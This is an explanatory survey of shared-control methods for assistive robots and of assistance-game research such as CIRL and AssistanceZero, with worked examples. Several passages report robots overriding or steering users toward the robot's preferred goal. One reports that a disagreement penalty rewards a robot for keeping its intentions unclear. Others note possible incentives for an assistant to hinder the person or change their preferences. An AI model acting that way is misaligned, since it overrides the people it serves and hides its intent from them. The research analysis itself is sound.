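A person steering a robot continuously gives it information without being asked. Someone eating with a robotic feeding arm pushes a joystick towards the bread, and a wheelchair user pushes one towards the door. This information changes what the robot needs from its model of the person.

In the arch game, the person moves blocks by hand, so the robot has to cope with whatever they do to the table. A joystick command, by contrast, has no effect until the robot's software acts on it. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* points out that a robot that only maximised task performance would therefore always head for the goal it rated best and ignore the user. An adversarial model of the user is unnecessary, since the software can discard any command. A joint plan would be just as odd, because it would choose the commands that are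 supposed to tell the robot what to do. The robot needs information about the user's goal.

The user's command is an instruction, which the robot has reason to respect even if another movement would be quicker. It is also a noisy signal of what the user wants. A joystick usually controls fewer directions of movement than a robot arm has, and a brain-computer interface, which turns recorded brain activity into commands, misreads some of that activity. Executing every command literally would reproduce these limits and errors in the arm's movement. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa therefore have the robot predict what the user intends and help with that.

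### Mixing the user's command with the robot's

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, develop this into a general scheme called policy blending. The robot predicts the user's goal, works out how it would move towards that goal by itself, and mixes the two commands:

$$u = (1-c)\,u_H + c\,u_R.$$

Here $u_H$ is the user's command, $u_R$ is the robot's command, and $c$ is the robot's share of control, which grows with the robot's confidence. Systems that hand control back and forth fit the same formula, with $c$ switching between 0 and 1.

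Suppose a cup is ahead of the robot's hand and to the left, and a canteen is ahead and to the right. The robot starts with equal probabilities that the user wants the cup or the canteen. The user then pushes the joystick forward and slightly left, which on its own would move the hand 10 centimetres per second forward and 2 to the left. If such a push is three times as likely from someone who wants the cup as from someone who wants the canteen, the probability that the user wants the cup rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

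One simple measure of confidence is the gap between the probabilities of the most and least likely goals, which is now 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Let the robot's share equal this gap. To reach the cup by itself, the robot would move 6 centimetres per second forward and 8 to the left, so the blended command is

$$0.5\,(10,\,2) + 0.5\,(6,\,8) = (8,\,5).$$

After a second push like the first, the probability that the user wants the cup is 0.9 and the robot's share of control is 0.8. The hand now moves 6.8 forward and 6.8 left, even though the user is still pushing almost straight ahead.

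Choosing $c$ is the difficult part. In a user study, Dragan and Srinivasa found that the right amount of help depends on the context, including the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is. This finding doesn't give a single formula for $c$, and designers have tried many, based on measures ranging from the smoothness of the motion to the user's past reliability.

### Two safe courses that average into a collision

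Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, argues that the formula has a flaw that no choice of $c$ can fix. The formula combines one command from the user with one from the robot. If there are several good ways to proceed, the user and the robot may have picked different ones, and the average of two good commands can be a bad one.

Suppose a wheelchair is heading for a pillar. Allowing for the width of the chair, the pillar blocks everything within half a metre of the centre line. The user steers to pass 1 metre to the left of the centre. The robot rates the right side slightly better and steers to pass 1 metre to the right. Both courses are safe, but the blended course lies at $2c - 1$ metres from the centre, with negative numbers on the left:

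| Robot's share $c$ | Blended course | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.8 metres left | Passes, but closer to the pillar than the user intended |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | Within half a metre of the centre | Hits the pillar |
| 0.9 | 0.8 metres right | Passes, but overrides a safe choice by the user |

So the robot makes the user's course slightly worse, causes a crash or takes over.

Trautman's alternative treats the user, the robot and the people around them as parts of one probability model and looks for the most probable combination of paths. Simplified to this example, each safe path $i$ gets the score

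$$\beta_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{(h-\mu_i)^2}{2v}\right),$$

where $\beta_i$ rates the path for safety and efficiency, $\mu_i$ is its position, $h$ is the user's intended position and $v$ sets how far the robot may stray from it. Say the right-hand path has a rating of 0.6, the left-hand path 0.4, and $v$ is 0.5. The right-hand path is 2 metres from where the user wants to go, which cuts its score to about 0.01. The left-hand path keeps its 0.4, so the robot helps the user pass on the left.

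Linear blending is a special case of this model, in which the robot has a single best path with bell-shaped uncertainty around it and takes the user's command literally. Trautman proves that blending is optimal when the predictions for the user and the robot each have one peak. When either has several peaks, blending is in general suboptimal for the combination of agreement with the user, safety and efficiency, regardless of how agreement is measured.

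In practice the fault may occur less often than the proof suggests. A wheelchair recalculates the blend many times a second, and once it has drifted a little to the left, the robot's own best path may switch to that side. With equal shares, though, the chair stays on the centre line and the robot's best path doesn't switch. A shield of the kind Inala and colleagues built could stop the chair before the pillar, but it would then be stuck there. Trautman reports no experiments, so the paper shows that blending can fail this way but not how often it does.

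Trautman also objects that many blending systems count the same evidence twice. In the cup example, the user's push to the left raises the probability that the user wants the cup, which makes the robot's own command point left. The same push then enters the blend again as the user's command. This is statistically unsound. But if the push is an instruction as well as evidence of what the user wants, some double use is deliberate. The robot infers the user's goal from the push, and also stays close to the push because the user asked for that movement.

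### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending has another weakness, which appears at the start of the example. The cup and the canteen are equally likely, so the robot's confidence is zero and it does not help, even though moving forward would bring the hand closer to both.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) has the robot help with all the possible goals at once. It models the task as a POMDP in which the user's goal is hidden and the user's commands are the only observations. The robot assumes that people act fairly efficiently to reach their goal, so a command that would be inefficient for reaching the canteen counts as evidence against the canteen. The arm's actual movement doesn't count as evidence, because a robot that had started towards the cup by itself would then take its own progress as a sign that the user wanted the cup.

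Solving this POMDP exactly is intractable, so Javdani and colleagues approximate the expected cost of a robot action $a$ by

$$Q(b,a,u) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x,a,u).$$

Here $b(g)$ is the current probability of goal $g$, $x$ is the position of the arm, and $u$ is the user's command. $Q_g$ is the cost of taking action $a$ now and then acting optimally for goal $g$. The sum would be exact if the robot learned the true goal right after this step, which explains the term "hindsight".

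A robot that assumes it will learn the user's goal whatever it does never acts just to find it out. Sadigh's car, by contrast, edged towards another driver to see whether they were paying attention. Javdani and colleagues consider the approximation well suited to shared control, because the user keeps providing evidence by steering and would be frustrated by a robot that opposed them as a test.

Their cost function also penalises the squared difference between the robot's action and the user's command. To a first approximation, the robot then follows the user's command plus a pull towards each goal, weighted by that goal's probability. In the example, let each pull be 3 centimetres per second forward and 4 towards the object's side:

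| Evidence so far | Probability of the cup | Robot's share under blending | What hindsight optimisation adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 3 forward |
| One push | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3 forward, 2 left |
| Two pushes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3 forward, 3.2 left |

At the start, the sideways pulls cancel and the forward ones add up, so the robot helps with the part of the movement that both goals share.

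This method also averages, but over costs instead of commands. If the cost function includes the pillar, hitting it has a high cost whatever the user wants, so the average cost is high too. For a single object, the robot uses the grasp with the lowest cost from where the hand is instead of averaging the possible grasps, which avoids aiming between two good ones. However, the cost function in the experiment was very simple and left out obstacles.

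In that experiment, 10 people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. They finished significantly faster and with significantly less joystick input using hindsight optimisation, but tended to say they preferred blending. Hindsight optimisation saved the most time on trials where blending had been slowest, but this pattern would tend to appear anyway, because the time saved is the blending time minus the hindsight optimisation time.

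Some of the gain may come from how the researchers set up the blending. They computed its confidence as $\max(0,\, 1 - d/D)$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest grasp, so blending gave no help beyond the distance $D$. The other method helped from the starting position. A confidence measure based on probabilities might have let blending start earlier and narrowed the gap, at least when one object was clearly more likely than the others.

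The recordings also show people adapting to the help. Some who liked the new method let the robot do most of the moving and gave just enough input to correct it. One never steered along one of the three axes, because the robot always moved towards all the objects in that direction. The model, however, assumes that people steer as if they had no assistance. The robot still worked, since a user who steers less provides less evidence but not necessarily misleading evidence. The adaptation matters more where a proof relies on the same assumption.

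### Changing the user's driving as little as possible

Neither method guarantees anything about the resulting motion. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016) adds a formal specification to blending. In its example, a wheelchair crosses a room where a robotic vacuum cleaner wanders. The designers have data on how the cleaner moves, but the user may not be able to judge its movements, and the obvious route to the exit carries a high risk of collision.

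*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, by the same group, gives an improved version of the method:

1. The researchers record a user's commands in a simulator and infer a strategy $\pi_h(a \mid s)$, the probability that the user gives command $a$ in situation $s$.
2. Software calculates how likely this strategy is to meet the specification, for instance to reach the exit without a crash.
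3. If the probability is too low, the software looks for a repaired strategy $\pi$ that meets the specification and stays as close as possible to the user's.
4. It then computes commands for the robot that, mixed with the user's, produce the repaired strategy.

The third step solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{s,a} \big|\pi_h(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big| \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_\pi(\text{exit without a crash}) \ge \beta.$$

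The software picks a maximum deviation and checks whether any strategy within that deviation of the user's strategy reaches the required probability $\beta$. If one does, it tries a smaller deviation; if not, it tries a larger one. Each check solves a standard optimisation problem and halves the remaining range, so seven checks find the smallest deviation to within 0.01.

This method combines the probabilities of the user's and the robot's choices and draws one movement at random, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa blend the movements themselves. If the user chooses left, the robot chooses right, and both have equal weight, the chair is equally likely to go left or right. It never averages the two and drives at the pillar, but it could waver because it draws again at each step.

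Five people drove the simulated wheelchair. The paper gives detailed results for one of them, on an 8-by-8 grid with one moving obstacle. The chair went in the chosen direction only 70% of the time. The specification required a probability of at least 0.7 of reaching the target without a crash, and the user's inferred strategy achieved 0.546. The repaired strategy met the requirement without changing the probability of any command by more than 0.03, while an earlier method from the group needed changes of up to 0.15. The computation took about half a minute on this grid and about 28 minutes on a 20-by-20 grid.

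Changes of at most three percentage points can have a large effect because they compound over a journey. If a chair makes 15 moves and each is safe with probability 0.96, it arrives safely 54% of the time. At 0.977 per move, it arrives safely 71% of the time.

When the specification is demanding, even the smallest change that satisfies it can be large. In a second case study, users steered a simulated drone that had to visit a series of regions while avoiding enemy aircraft. With a required probability of 0.7 and a generous time limit, the largest change was 0.054. Raising the probability to 0.9 and cutting the time limit to a quarter increased the largest change to 0.598, so in some situations the drone did something quite different from what its operator would have done. A designer who tightens the specification takes control away from the user, and this calculation shows how much.

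### What the proof covers when the user is different

The guarantee assumes that the user behaves according to the inferred strategy. Let $w$ be the user's share in a given situation, $\pi_r$ the robot's computed strategy and $\pi'_h$ what the user really does. The blend is then

$$w\,\pi'_h + (1-w)\,\pi_r = \pi + w\,(\pi'_h - \pi_h).$$

An error in the user model affects the chair's behaviour in proportion to the user's share of control. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 that the user goes forward near the vacuum cleaner, the repaired strategy lowers the chair's probability of going forward to 0.57, and the user's share is one half. The robot's own strategy must then go forward with probability 0.54. If the real user always pushes forward there, the chair goes forward with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.77. With a user's share of one tenth, the same error would raise the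 chair's probability from 0.57 to only 0.61.

The proof is therefore most robust where the user has the least influence. The designers gave the user a low share of control in situations where the user's own strategy was unlikely to reach the target, which limits the harm from a wrong model there. Elsewhere, the calculated 0.7 is not proven for a user who differs from the model, although the chair may still do that well or better.

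With 1,060 samples, the probability of success calculated from the inferred strategy is within 0.05 of the true figure with 99% confidence. This margin accounts for the chance that the recorded commands were untypical, but it assumes that the user's habits stay the same, that every command is an attempt to meet the specification, and that the user does not adapt to the assistance. Collecting more data does not correct errors that arise when these assumptions are false.

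People will probably adapt, as some did in the grasping experiment. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that people may give less input as they come to trust a system's autonomy. A wheelchair user who learns that the chair avoids the vacuum cleaner may stop steering around it, so the chair's help would make the model wrong.

The software can compute a new protocol for a user who has changed, but it needs a new model of that user. In one drone test, the researchers changed the probabilities in the user's strategy by up to 0.5 each and ran the synthesis again. With a requirement of 0.7, the new repaired strategy stayed within 0.04 of the altered one. So the method works for very different users, but each needs their own protocol, and the robot has to detect when the old one no longer fits. The 2026 controller by Ascencio Trejo and colleagues partly addresses this by estimating the person's behaviour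 while they steer.

### Users who choose a bad goal

The methods so far assume that the user's goal is correct and improve only the route. But a user might steer the robot's hand to a grasp that will not hold, or put a heavy item on top of a fragile one. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* covers the case where the robot has a better goal than the user's and must decide whether to guide the user toward it.

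The method reuses the adaptability $\alpha$ from the table-carrying study, defined here as the probability that the user switches to the robot's goal at each step. The robot estimates $\alpha$ and the user's goal together, because a joystick command reveals neither with certainty. In the table-carrying task, the robot had a practical reason to give in, because the table doesn't move if the two partners try to move it in opposite directions. A robot arm loses no time by ignoring the joystick, so the researchers had to add an explicit penalty for disagreeing with the user.

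In their experiment, the better goal was worth 11 points, the worse one was worth 10, and each step of open disagreement subtracted 0.32. A user who switches with probability $\alpha$ at each step disagrees for $1/\alpha$ steps on average. Ignoring the task's limited length, insisting gains 1 point and loses an average of $0.32/\alpha$, so it raises the expected score if $\alpha$ is above 0.32. As with the table, the robot has to learn $\alpha$ from how the user responds.

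The penalty depends on how clearly the user can tell that the robot is heading for the other goal. A movement straight ahead, which fits both goals equally, is penalized only half as much as a clear turn toward the other goal. This is a reasonable way to model annoyance, but it also rewards the robot for keeping its intentions unclear. In the simulations, some completely stubborn users ended up at the robot's goal. These users had steered forward at first, and by the time the robot inferred that they would not adapt, it was so close to its own goal that it continued there.

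The researchers tested the method with 51 people, who used a joystick to have a robot arm clear two bottles off a table. Participants first chose which bottle to take, and the researchers then set the other one as the better goal. Each person did the task three times with one of three robots:

- **Always insisting.** This robot reached the better goal every time, and people trusted it significantly less than the adaptive one.
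- **Always following.** Of 17 people, 15 steered to their original choice in all three trials.
- **Adapting.** Of 16 people, 12 went to the robot's bottle at least once, and 9 did so in the final trial. Their trust in the robot was not significantly lower than with the robot that always followed.

The participants gave way to the robot although they knew of no reason to prefer the other bottle. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and only the robot's reward function distinguished them. The researchers had also told participants who used the adaptive robot that it had "a mind of its own". As in the table study, the result does not show that the robot's way was worth adopting.

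The arch game shows how a robot can be mistaken about which goal is better. Suppose a user steers the arm toward the far side of the table, where the arch takes 5 units of energy. The robot calculates that the near side takes 1 and starts to resist. But the user has seen a colleague coming to collect blocks from the near side, which would raise the energy needed there to 7. The robot wrongly rates the near side as better because its model leaves out the colleague.

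Resistance is easiest to defend when the robot has information the user lacks and the mistake would be hard to undo. For example, an arm can measure that its grip on a glass is slipping, and the glass may break if it falls. But the arm has no comparable knowledge of which bottle the user wants first. Kress-Gazit and colleagues say the robot should also assess the user's ability to do the task and their current state, such as fatigue. They warn against helping too much, particularly in rehabilitation, where the patient is supposed to do the work. A rehabilitation robot may therefore have to let a patient make a clumsy movement that a feeding arm should correct.

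### Learned copilots

Newer systems, which researchers often call copilots, learn some or all of the assistance from data. They are especially useful for brain-computer interfaces, whose commands are noisier than a joystick's. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Lee and colleagues used electroencephalography, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp and needs no surgery. One copilot helped users move a cursor, and another helped them pick up and place blocks with a robot arm. With the cursor copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times the unaided rate. The same participant could also use the arm to move blocks to randomly chosen places, which they could not do without the copilot.

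Sharing control takes little away from someone who can barely steer unaided, and it lets them do a task they could not do before.

Generative models can also correct a user's commands. *To the Noise and Back*, a 2023 paper by Yoneda and colleagues, uses a diffusion model trained on actions from successful attempts at a task. The model learns to generate similar actions by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. To correct a command, the copilot adds some noise to it and uses the model to remove that noise, which tends to shift the command towards something a successful operator would have done. Adding more noise increases the correction, from leaving the command almost unchanged to replacing it.

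The amount of noise acts much like the robot's share $c$ in blending, so a designer must still decide how far the copilot may depart from the user's command. But the correction works differently. If the training examples include passing the pillar on either side and the copilot adds only moderate noise, it will most likely turn a command to pass on the left into a better way of passing on the left. Unlike the cup-and-canteen methods, the copilot also needs no list of possible goals.

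It does need examples of success, and these limit what it will help with. If everyone in the training data used the feeding arm to pick up food, the arm may steer the spoon back towards the bowl when a user wants to push the bowl away.

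## Assistance games: when the person's goal is the robot's goal

A feeding arm that resists its user is working towards a goal the user doesn't have. Research on AI alignment treats this mismatch as a general problem for machines that act on people's behalf. In one proposed solution, the assistance game, the robot's only goal is to achieve what the person wants, which it has to learn as they work together.

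Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the idea its standard form, known as CIRL, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They see two problems with using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind Sadigh's driver model, for alignment. First, a robot that adopted the inferred goals as its own would learn to want coffee for itself from watching its owner's morning routine. Second, the method assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as if alone, so it doesn't allow for the person showing the robot where the spare coffee is.

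### One reward that only the person knows

In a CIRL game, a person and a robot both receive the reward

$$R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $a_H$ and $a_R$ are their actions, and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$, and the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both see the state and each other's actions. Because they share the reward, the robot gains by learning $\theta$ and the person gains by making it easy to learn, so the designer doesn't need to add a separate reward for teaching.

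*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a kitchen as its example. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes) but can't tell the robot which. At each step, the person and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or nothing.

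To find the best pair of policies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees what both agents see, but not $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator picks an action for the robot and a decision rule for the person, which lists an action for every goal they might have. For example, the coordinator could have the robot prepare bread and give the person the rule "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The person takes the action listed for their goal, and the coordinator uses that action to update the probability of each goal. The game now has a single decision-maker and only $\theta$ is hidden, which makes it a POMDP.

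The coordinator solves

$$\max_{\pi_H}\,\max_{\pi_R}\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_{H,t}, a_{R,t}; \theta)\Big],$$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the two policies and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. This is the controllable model again, with a double maximum over rewards in place of the double minimum over costs. The person's goal is private, but their way of acting on it is the planner's choice, as in a joint task plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that this assumes designers can program both agents, which is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they think the solutions could help train people to be better teachers.

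The number of decision rules also grows quickly. If the person and the robot each have four possible actions and there are four recipes, the coordinator has $4^4 \times 4 = 1{,}024$ options at every step. Malik and colleagues reduced this number by using the fact that the person knows the goal. Given a candidate plan for how the robot responds to each action, the software can compute the person's best action directly, so it only has to consider the robot's four options. In a game with three recipes and two ingredients, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory.

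### A person who acts as a teacher

The best joint policy can have the person do something that would make no sense if they were alone. In an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

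Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly better:

| | Person makes two staples | Person makes one of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the person's items | 1.02 | 1 |
| What the robot then makes | 90 staples | 50 of each |
| Value of the robot's items | 45.9 | 50 |
| **Total** | **46.92** | **51** |

Two staples would be the best choice for someone working alone, but the robot would conclude that the person strongly prefers staples. Making one of each instead gives up 0.02 but gets the person 4.1 more from the robot. In general, two staples lead to a total value of $92(1-\theta)$ and one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better when $\theta$ is above 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, below 51/92 (about 0.55). Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

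In the kitchen example, the person can even show the robot which recipe they want by doing nothing. The robot starts with the meat. A person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, while one who wants a sandwich waits, because bread fits both recipes and adding it wouldn't show which one they want. The robot infers from the pause that the person wants a sandwich, and both add bread at the next step.

This works only if the person and the robot agree on what a pause means. In the arch game, suppose the person wants to save the robot's energy, and only they know whether they will have to take blocks from the near side. Both cases are equally likely, and the person can tap the table before the robot chooses a side.

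| What a tap means to the person | What a tap means to the robot | Average energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I need those blocks" | "I need those blocks" | 3 |
| "Go ahead" | "Go ahead" | 3 |
| "I need those blocks" | "Go ahead" | 6 |

If the person and the robot give the tap the same meaning, whichever it is, the robot does as well as if it could predict the person perfectly. If they give it different meanings, the robot builds near when the person needs the blocks, which scores 7, and out of reach when they don't, which scores 5. Lower scores are better, so the robot would do better to ignore the tap and always build near, which averages 4. A coordinator avoids the problem by picking one meaning for both agents, but a real person and robot have no coordinator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that several joint policies can be equally good and leave the coordination problem to future work.

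### Making the person part of the environment

The alternative is to settle on a model of the person first and then solve for the robot alone:

$$\max_{\pi_R}\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_{H,t}, a_{R,t}; \theta)\Big] \quad\text{with } \pi_H \text{ fixed.}$$

Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that this, too, is a POMDP. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues call it an assistance POMDP in *AssistanceZero* (2025). The person's goal is still hidden, but their behaviour is now a known part of the robot's surroundings, like the chance that a grasp fails.

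The main advantage is that the designer can build the model from observations of real people, including their mistakes, so the robot uses the conventions people already have. If recordings show that people tap when they need the blocks, the robot learns to interpret a tap that way, and nobody has to instruct the person.

The robot can no longer agree with the person on something better. If people in the recordings never tap, the planner won't use taps, although a pair that tapped would save energy. The model also doesn't update when the person's behavior changes. Someone who notices that a tap sends the robot away may start tapping whenever they want space, and the robot will keep interpreting the tap as a need for blocks.

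Malik and colleagues offer a compromise in which the person responds to the robot and can still teach it, but can also make mistakes. The probability of each human action is proportional to $\exp(\beta\, Q_H)$, where $Q_H$ is the action's value given how the robot plans to respond and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks good actions. The designer has to choose $\beta$ and assume that the person anticipates the robot's responses.

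### When the person plays a different part

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show what can happen if the robot expects no teaching. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, starting from a stack of two. The first shape needs the next block beside the stack. The second needs one block beside the stack and one on top, in either order.

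Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of $b$, and the person wants it and puts a block beside the stack. Someone acting as if alone would always do this for the first shape and half the time for the second, so the probability rises to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ was 0.25, it rises to 0.4, and the robot still completes the second shape. A block on top would only have reinforced the robot's mistake. Whenever $b$ is below one third, no move by the person can stop the robot from building the wrong shape.

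A robot that expects the person to teach it can infer more. Someone who wanted the second shape would put a block on top, because that would show which shape they wanted, so the robot concludes from a block at the side that they want the first. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method, the robot makes this inference by simulating a person who acts as if alone, then a robot that learns from that person, then a person who anticipates that robot. They prove that for a certain class of games, one such round is enough to reach an optimal pair of strategies.

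But the person may not know that they are supposed to teach. If they want the first shape a quarter of the time, as the robot assumes, the example gives these success rates:

| | Robot expects no teaching | Robot expects teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person acts as if alone | 75% | 62.5% |
| Person teaches | 75% | 100% |

The robot that expects teaching misreads anyone who wants the second shape and happens to start at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer the general worry about misreading by arguing that such a robot gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is wrong. That is true here, because anyone who knows how the robot reads their moves can get either shape. It doesn't help a newcomer on the first attempt, though one who sees the wrong shape go up may work out what to do next time.

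In simulations by Malik and colleagues, the robot's expectation mattered much less than the person's behaviour. They used a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes and counted how often the pair prepared the right one. For robots that assumed a person who makes no mistakes, the results were:

| | Robot expects teaching | Robot expects no teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person teaches | 100% | 100% |
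| Person teaches but makes mistakes | 96% | 97% |
| Person acts as if alone | 74% | 70% |
| Person acts as if alone and makes mistakes | 36% | 38% |

Expecting a teacher barely hurt the robot's performance in this kitchen, unlike in the block example, but it couldn't make up for a person who didn't teach. Allowing for mistakes helped somewhat. With the person in the last row, a robot that expected the person to make mistakes and not to teach succeeded 48% of the time.

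Malik and colleagues provide only thin evidence on whether real people teach. In their pilot study, 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. With two to four recipes, the robots did about equally well, but with five recipes the one that expected teaching was significantly more successful. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. The researchers had told participants which robot expected to be taught, so the study doesn't show that people teach without being asked. But many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

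### A model of the person that includes mistakes

*Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) objects to CIRL because the person's policy may be too complicated to explain or learn. It uses a fixed model of the person instead, but a model of someone working alone wouldn't suit the task. In a small grid world, the person and the robot must together repair each of two broken devices after the person has fetched a component. A sensible person's behaviour therefore depends on the robot's, which the planner hasn't computed yet.

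They get around this by starting from a joint plan and then loosening it:

1. For each goal the person might have, the software imagines that the person also controls the robot and sees what it sees. It computes the value $Q(b, a_H, a_R)$ of every pair of actions, where $b$ is the belief about the current situation.
2. It drops that assumption and converts the values into probabilities for the person's actions,
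$$P(a_H \mid b) \propto \sum_{a_R} \exp\!\big(Q(b,a_H,a_R)/T\big).$$
3. It stores these in a controller, a graph in which each node gives the probability of each action and the next node depends on what the person did and saw.
4. It merges the controllers for all goals into one, makes that part of the robot's environment, and solves the resulting POMDP.

The modelled person takes only the best actions when the setting $T$ is 0, and makes more mistakes at higher values. In the experiments, the person preferred to repair either the left or the right device first, and the robot didn't know which.

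| What the robot plans for | Success with simulated people | Success with real people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A partner who follows the joint plan | 0% | Not tested |
| One exact routine for each goal | 3% | Not tested |
| Only the best actions ($T = 0$) | 14% | 16% |
| Some mistakes ($T = 0.3$) | 79% | 81% |
| More mistakes ($T = 0.5$) | 87% | 75% |

The simulated people came from the same method, with $T$ at 0.5, so they suited its robots better than they suited the joint plan. The results with real people are more convincing. Ten people played eight rounds with each of three robots. The players often forgot to fetch a component and had to go back for it. Two of the robots usually recovered, but the one that expected only the best actions had no response and got stuck repeating itself, and none of the ten players chose it as the most comfortable to work with.

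This tolerance takes a lot of computing. On a grid of 12 cells, planning for only the best actions took 101 seconds, and planning for the most erratic person took almost two hours.

### Houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues tried a much larger assistance game, in which an AI assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint. The world has 1,100 cells and ten types of block, counting air, which allows more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Both players gain a point for every correct change and lose a point for every wrong one.

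With a standard learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this might give the assistant a reason to keep the person from building. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict both the blueprint and the person's next action. During training, it uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves.

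The assistant also needs a model of the person to train with. The researchers compared eight, using 18 recorded building sessions by five people. Two models simply maximised the reward, three imitated the recordings, and three combined imitation with planning. The best of each kind, with the lowest prediction error, compares with real people as follows:

| Model of the person | Error in predicting people building alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
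| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates and plans | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The first model builds far faster than people and predicts their actions poorly. The second predicts each action well, but its small errors add up and it falls behind. When the researchers tested each assistant with all eight models, the assistants trained with a reward-maximising partner did worst, and those trained with the combined models generally did best. An imitation model that remembered earlier actions also predicted people better than one that used only the current state, so the usual assumption that people act only on the current state and their goal leaves out useful information.

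With the combined model as its partner, the finished AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the partner's block placements and removals from 245 to 179. After a practice round, sixteen real players each built the same house four times: alone, with this assistant, with one trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human.

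The assistant also responded to the players' corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and after the player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. It had learned in training that people break blocks that aren't in the blueprint, so it didn't need a jointly computed policy in which breaking a block means "too high". An assistant with a fixed model of a person can therefore still learn from them, as long as their natural behavior reveals what they want.

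### Learning to work together

A person and a robot who interact repeatedly don't have to start with the right conventions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs who play many rounds and learn separately. In each round the person has a goal and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. With the paper's algorithms, the pair's average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the problem classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

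The person settles on a way of acting and changes it rarely, while the assistant keeps adjusting. In the arch game, the person would stick to one meaning for a tap, and the robot would learn from the energy it wastes that it had the meaning backwards. This seems sensible, but the guarantee still requires the person to run a particular algorithm, which keeps recomputing a joint policy from all their past goals. The designer still dictates how the person learns, though no longer what they do in each situation. The guarantee also assumes that the assistant's behaviour doesn't affect which goals the person has later, which excludes the incentives to change people's preferences that Carroll and colleagues describe.

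All of these methods assume that the person has a reward function to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that this may be false. If someone's values can't be measured on a common scale, no single function describes them, and making the robot uncertain about which function is right doesn't solve the problem. This objection is weak when the task is building a house from a blueprint, but stronger for a robot that helps at home, where a person may want both to be spared effort and to do things for themselves, with no fixed way to weigh one against the other.

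*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) avoids inferring the goal. Its assistant instead tries to increase the person's empowerment (their ability to control their surroundings), which is useful when there are too many possible goals to list. In the arch game, such a robot might keep the blocks within the person's reach. But this alone won't finish an arch, so the robot still needs some idea of what the person wants to build.

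## What a wrong model of the person costs

A robot that plans for the worst case will do at least as well as it calculated, provided the person keeps to the moves in its model, while one that counts on full cooperation can do no better than it calculated. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent chooses a branch worth 3 points because it expects good play from its opponent, and a mistake by the opponent raises the result to 7. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for the 8 points that the two players can reach together, and a mistake by its partner leaves it with 1, the worst possible result.

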